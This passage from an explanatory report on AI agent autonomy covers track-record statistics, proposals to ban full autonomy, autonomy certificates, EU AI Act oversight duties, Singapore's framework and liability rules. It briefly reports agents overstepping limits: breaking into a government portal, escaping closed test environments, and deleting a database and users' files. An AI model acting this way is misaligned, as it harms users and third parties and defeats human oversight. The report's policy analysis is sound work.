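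What counts as one action also matters. In Zeltser's firewall example, two clean quarters were a reason to let an agent delete old rules without approval. The clean-up happens monthly, so two quarters include only six runs, and the true rate of bad runs could be as high as 39%. Counting each deletion separately would overstate the evidence, because one misunderstanding could affect every deletion in a run. If each run deleted 50 rules, the 300 clean deletions would show a failure rate of at most 1% only if they were independent.

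The same caution applies to a record that mixes easy and dangerous actions. If 290 of the 300 actions only read files and 10 deleted them, the agent has a record of 10 deletions, and its failure rate on deletions could be as high as 26%.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed only 39% of the silent defects in an agent's code. If a company noticed failures at that rate, the true failure rate could be about 2.5% even after 300 apparently clean actions. If it noticed only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the true rate could be about 7%. The company should also count any bad action that a person blocks during the trial as a failure by the agent, because nobody will be there to block it later.

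A rule for withdrawing autonomy needs similar care. Suppose a company can tolerate minor failures in 0.1% of actions, and its agent takes 1,000 actions a month. An agent exactly meeting this standard would still have a 63% chance of at least one failure each month, so a company that withdrew autonomy after any failure would usually do so within two months. Tracking the rate of minor failures makes more sense. One failure in 300 actions raises the highest plausible rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the agent would need about 470 actions in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. After a serious failure, such as deleting a customer's data, the company should immediately restore the approval requirement and find out what happened.

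Once a company stops reviewing every action, it stops learning about most of them. Spot checks can add to the record, but only slowly. If the company checked a random 5% of 1,000 actions a month, it would need six months to collect 300 checks, and by then it might well have changed the model.

A new model needs its own track record, even if it is better on average. Chatrath and colleagues propose rerunning the evaluation after any material change to the agent, its tools or its environment. A company can make this much faster by saving past cases with their correct outcomes. It could then test a new model on 300 old refund requests in a sandbox in an afternoon, without paying out any refunds, and require approval again only for the kinds of refund where the new model does worse.

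## Bans, certificates and legal duties

A company can test its agent carefully and still give it too much autonomy, because the company collects the gains while other people may bear the harm. Suppose the refund agent is right 97% of the time and an average error costs $200, but $180 of that falls on customers the agent wrongly turns away. The company's expected loss is only $0.60 per refund (0.03 × $20), so it saves money by skipping a $3 review, while customers lose $5.40 per refund on average. Sometimes the people at risk have no dealings with the company. The Australian government had no say in how much autonomy OpenAI gave the agent that broke into its Medicare portal.

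### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face argue that nobody should build agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They consider how ceding more control to an agent affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks. But errors compound, and an agent with access to more of a person's accounts can expose more of their private life.

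Their most specific argument is about security. If developers control the code that an agent can use, they can build in limits, such as blocking communication with third parties. An agent that writes new code might open a security hole that no developer foresaw, find a way around a safety rule, or combine several harmless steps into a harmful sequence. The researchers see no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

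They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and only a comparison of separate warning systems revealed the error. This is a good argument for leaving decisions to people when a mistake would be catastrophic. But the people in 1980 had an independent source of information, which someone reading an agent's approval prompt often lacks.

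Feng and colleagues suggest two exceptions. The first is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. That is reasonable if the environment is in fact closed, but OpenAI's agents got out of theirs twice. The second is work so complex that a user's input makes the result worse. That is a good reason not to ask the user for corrections, but it doesn't justify taking away the user's ability to stop the agent.

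Some researchers hope that artificial general intelligence, which might be fully autonomous by definition, could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, and they want to build it. The Hugging Face researchers reply that people should keep some control over even such a system. They don't show how much that control would reduce the benefits, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

A ban would also need a workable definition of full autonomy. The paper's table of levels puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top, which includes most coding agents, even one that asks its user to approve every command. But the paper's written definition covers only code that goes beyond predefined constraints, so it would exclude a coding agent confined to a sandbox, even if the agent ran all night unsupervised. Neither version covers an agent that emails thousands of customers unsupervised,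 as long as it uses only tools that its developer wrote. Feng and colleagues would call that agent fully autonomous if its user could only read the logs and switch it off.

The paper's recommendations would be easier to turn into law. It calls for reliable ways to override agents and for ways to verify that an agent can't override the constraints people set. A government could require both without deciding what counts as full autonomy.

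### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a less drastic measure, the autonomy certificate. This is a digital document that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The process would work as follows:

1. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below a particular level.
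2. The outside body runs its own private tests.
3. If the results support the argument, the body issues a certificate for that level. If not, it asks for a revised agent or a revised argument.
4. If the agent's specifications or environment change, the certificate becomes invalid and the developer has to renew it.

For example, an agent that gained a tool for changing a database would need a new certificate, because the tool creates new situations in which the agent might need approval.

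Other developers, and other agents, could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. This would help a company that combines agents from several suppliers. If all the agents needed an operator, they would wait for instructions, and if none accepted input, the system would be hard to steer or audit. Testers could also use certificates to decide what to focus on. An agent that works alone needs close testing of its long-term planning, while one that consults its user needs testing of when and how it asks.

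Feng and colleagues suggest three kinds of certificate issuer: government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, and companies. A company that charges developers for certificates would have a reason to be lenient, since a developer who failed could try a competitor. A government agency wouldn't depend on those fees, but *Regulating AI Agents* argues that governments already struggle to provide the expertise and money needed to oversee agents.

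Frequent updates are a bigger problem. If a developer changed an agent's prompts every week and each renewal took ten days, the agent would rarely have a valid certificate. Feng and colleagues propose faster renewal for minor updates, but it is hard to know in advance which updates are minor. In Qu and colleagues' tests, removing one statement about what the agent could touch made Claude Code much more overeager. Users who connect their own tools could also invalidate a certificate without the developer knowing.

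A new model requires less retesting when ordinary software enforces the autonomy level. If a program holds every payment until a person approves it, it will still do so when the model changes, so the certificate's issuer would mainly need to check that the agent can't bypass the program. But an agent at the consultant level relies on its model to determine when to ask, so each new model would need a full test.

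Certificates also can't guarantee that users review what they approve. An approver-level certificate would confirm that an agent waits for permission, but waiting adds no protection if the user approves everything. An issuer could test users too, for example by measuring how many planted bad actions they refuse. The certificate would then apply only to one organisation's use of the agent, so every customer would need its own.

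Nobody appears to have issued an autonomy certificate yet. The EU's AI Act doesn't provide a substitute, because it generally lets the companies that develop AI systems assess their own compliance and requires outside assessment only in limited cases.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act contains the EU's main duty of human oversight for AI systems, but it doesn't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments published in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems with certain listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems with a listed use that are on the market by the 2027 date must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although any intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

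The listed uses cover eight areas, including education and the administration of justice. Many agents fall outside these areas. For example, an agent that writes ordinary business software probably isn't high-risk, however much autonomy it has, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it even after 2027.

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible while the systems are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. According to the text on activemind.legal, they must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified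 it.

Under the Act, providers must build oversight measures into the system or specify them for deployers, the organisations that use it. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if serious risks arise, and assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. But *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to put complex oversight measures into practice. A provider could therefore supply a good approval process that a deployer barely uses.

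The paper also questions whether Article 14 suits agents, because the article relies on people being able to follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. The criticism is fair for agents that send payments or delete data in seconds. It applies less to an agent that prepares drafts, because a person can discard a draft.

There is little official guidance on agents so far. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents aren't a separate legal category and that the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, though it describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary. In May 2026, the Commission also published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, which Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes as influential but not strictly binding. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, complex and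 agentic systems are assessed as a whole under the draft, and human oversight doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. This is sensible, since otherwise a company could avoid the rules by adding human approval as a formality.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to start with a complete list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. That list would be useful to any developer, because it shows what the agent could damage.

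Some binding rules now apply to agents. The AI Act prohibits some kinds of harmful manipulation, and since August 2026 it has imposed transparency duties on agents that interact with people or generate content. The Commission can consider a general-purpose model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk". If it does, the model's provider has extra risk-management duties. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts access to personal data and gives people rights over automated decisions about them. Safin and Balta treat such laws as limits on both axes, because they restrict which data and systems an agent can reach and reserve some decisions for people.

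Singapore's framework has more practical advice. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that following it is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA, which wrote the framework, accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and says the approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written reason before a person approves or refuses. If the approval system fails or no supervisor is available, the agent shouldn't act.

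One of IMDA's examples is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. It can read files freely, but it needs new permission to edit them in each session. It also explains complicated commands in plain language. Permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command, so users may approve too much, as many Claude Code users have. Tencent tries to limit this risk by having CodeBuddy ask again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed similar ones.

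Elsewhere, agents mostly fall under general laws that weren't written with them in mind. Data protection authorities in France, the UK and Spain have published commentary on agents, as Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports, but it doesn't create new legal duties.

### Does a click count as oversight?

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts by August 2026. It is unclear whether that kind of approval would satisfy Article 14, since the duty doesn't apply yet and wouldn't cover most coding work.

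The 97% alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide, and it treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. An organisation that finds this sign could plant bad actions and measure how many its reviewers catch. If they caught as few as Anthropic's testers did, the organisation would struggle to argue that its oversight was effective.

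The Act's treatment of automation bias is weaker than such a test. Providers have to enable people to be aware of the bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context cause it. A provider might try to comply with a warning in the manual, which probably wouldn't help much, since knowing of incidents didn't seem to make developers more careful in Wu and colleagues' survey.

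An automated reviewer can't satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the Act calls for oversight by "natural persons", meaning human beings. IMDA also recommends using agents to monitor other agents only as a complement to human oversight. But Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. A company could plausibly comply by having an automated reviewer check individual actions while a trained person monitors the agent, decides the doubtful cases and can stop it. This might well be safer than constantly asking a person for approval, since the automated reviewer caught far more than people did in Anthropic's test.

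A stop button isn't enough if the agent can do irreversible harm before anyone presses it. For irreversible actions, Safin and Balta recommend a checkpoint, where the agent always pauses at a fixed step, however confident it is. An auditor can verify that the pause exists, which is harder when the agent decides whether to ask. A developer can also have the agent save its changes as a draft, so the person at the checkpoint can inspect them before they take effect.

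### Who pays when an agent does harm

Legal duties are meant to prevent harm, and liability determines who pays when harm occurs. Liability can also help prevent harm, because a company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has more reason to supervise the agent. Under negligence law, an injured person usually has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, which usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities, the responsible party pays even if it was careful.

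*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that the think tank Interface published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes shifting liability from users to developers as autonomy rises. On its five-level scale, users would bear most of the liability at the lowest two levels, and developers would bear more of it at the top. Strict liability might be appropriate at level 5, and at level 4 if built-in checks didn't reduce the danger enough. The brief is inconsistent about level 3. One passage places it in the transition towards developer liability, while another groups it with the levels where users are in charge.

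The model for this proposal is British law on self-driving cars. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person in the car who could take control but isn't controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. This person generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, but can still commit offences that don't depend on the driving, such as being unfit to drive. According to the law firm Shoosmiths, an "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer, is responsible for how the car drives. A separate 2018 Act requires insurers to compensate accident victims and lets the insurers recover the money from whoever was at fault.

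Several of these rules have plausible equivalents for agents:

| Rule for self-driving cars | Possible equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|
| The user isn't responsible for how the car drives itself | The user isn't responsible for actions they couldn't reasonably control |
| The user becomes responsible again after the car asks them to take over and a set period has passed | The user is responsible for an approval only if they had enough time and information to decide |
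| The user loses protection by tampering with the car to use self-driving where it isn't authorised | A user who defeats a safeguard is responsible for the resulting harm |
| A regulator authorises the car before anyone uses the feature | None yet |
| An insurer pays the victim first | Specialised insurance, which Interface recommends |

The rule about taking over is especially useful because it depends on whether the user has a real chance to respond. If liability depended only on an agent's nominal autonomy level, a developer could add approval prompts and make users liable for mistakes that few people would have caught.

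Past incidents show how responsibility might be divided. The Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database didn't need his approval, so he had little control over it and Replit should bear most of the responsibility. Responsibility is harder to assign for the files that GPT-5.6 deleted. Most of the users had given the agent full access, but OpenAI offered that setting, so using it isn't much like tampering with a car. The users and OpenAI could reasonably share responsibility, with OpenAI's share depending partly on how clearly it had explained the danger.

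Interface also warns that if users of level 5 agents could never be held responsible, people might carelessly choose the most autonomous agent available. Users should still have to take reasonable care in choosing an agent and deciding what to use it for. This matters more for agents than for cars because no regulator has checked the agent first. For example, an organisation makes an important safety decision when it gives an agent its bank login.

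The British scheme has also been little tested in practice. Carrilho reported in September 2026 that the government was aiming for full implementation in 2027. Britain opened a legal route to driverless taxis in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service doesn't use it, as Popa explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). Its cars operate under private hire licences, which require a human driver. Cars also work in a narrower domain than general-purpose agents, and their accidents are usually easier to identify than a lost job opportunity or a leaked document.

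Liability changes a company's incentives only if victims can use it. Suppose the refund company pays $20 of each error itself and has to repay the other $180 only when a customer makes a successful claim. If one in ten affected customers succeeds, an average error costs the company $38, or $1.14 per refund, which is less than the $3 cost of a review. Even a perfect review would save the company money only if more than 44% of affected customers succeeded. To succeed, a customer would have to discover the mistake, work out whether the refund company or the agent's developer was responsible, and show that reasonable care would have prevented it. Detailed records of the agent's actions would make this easier. Insurance that paid victims first would spare them much of this work, and an insurer that kept paying for one agent's mistakes could charge more to cover that agent when it runs unsupervised.
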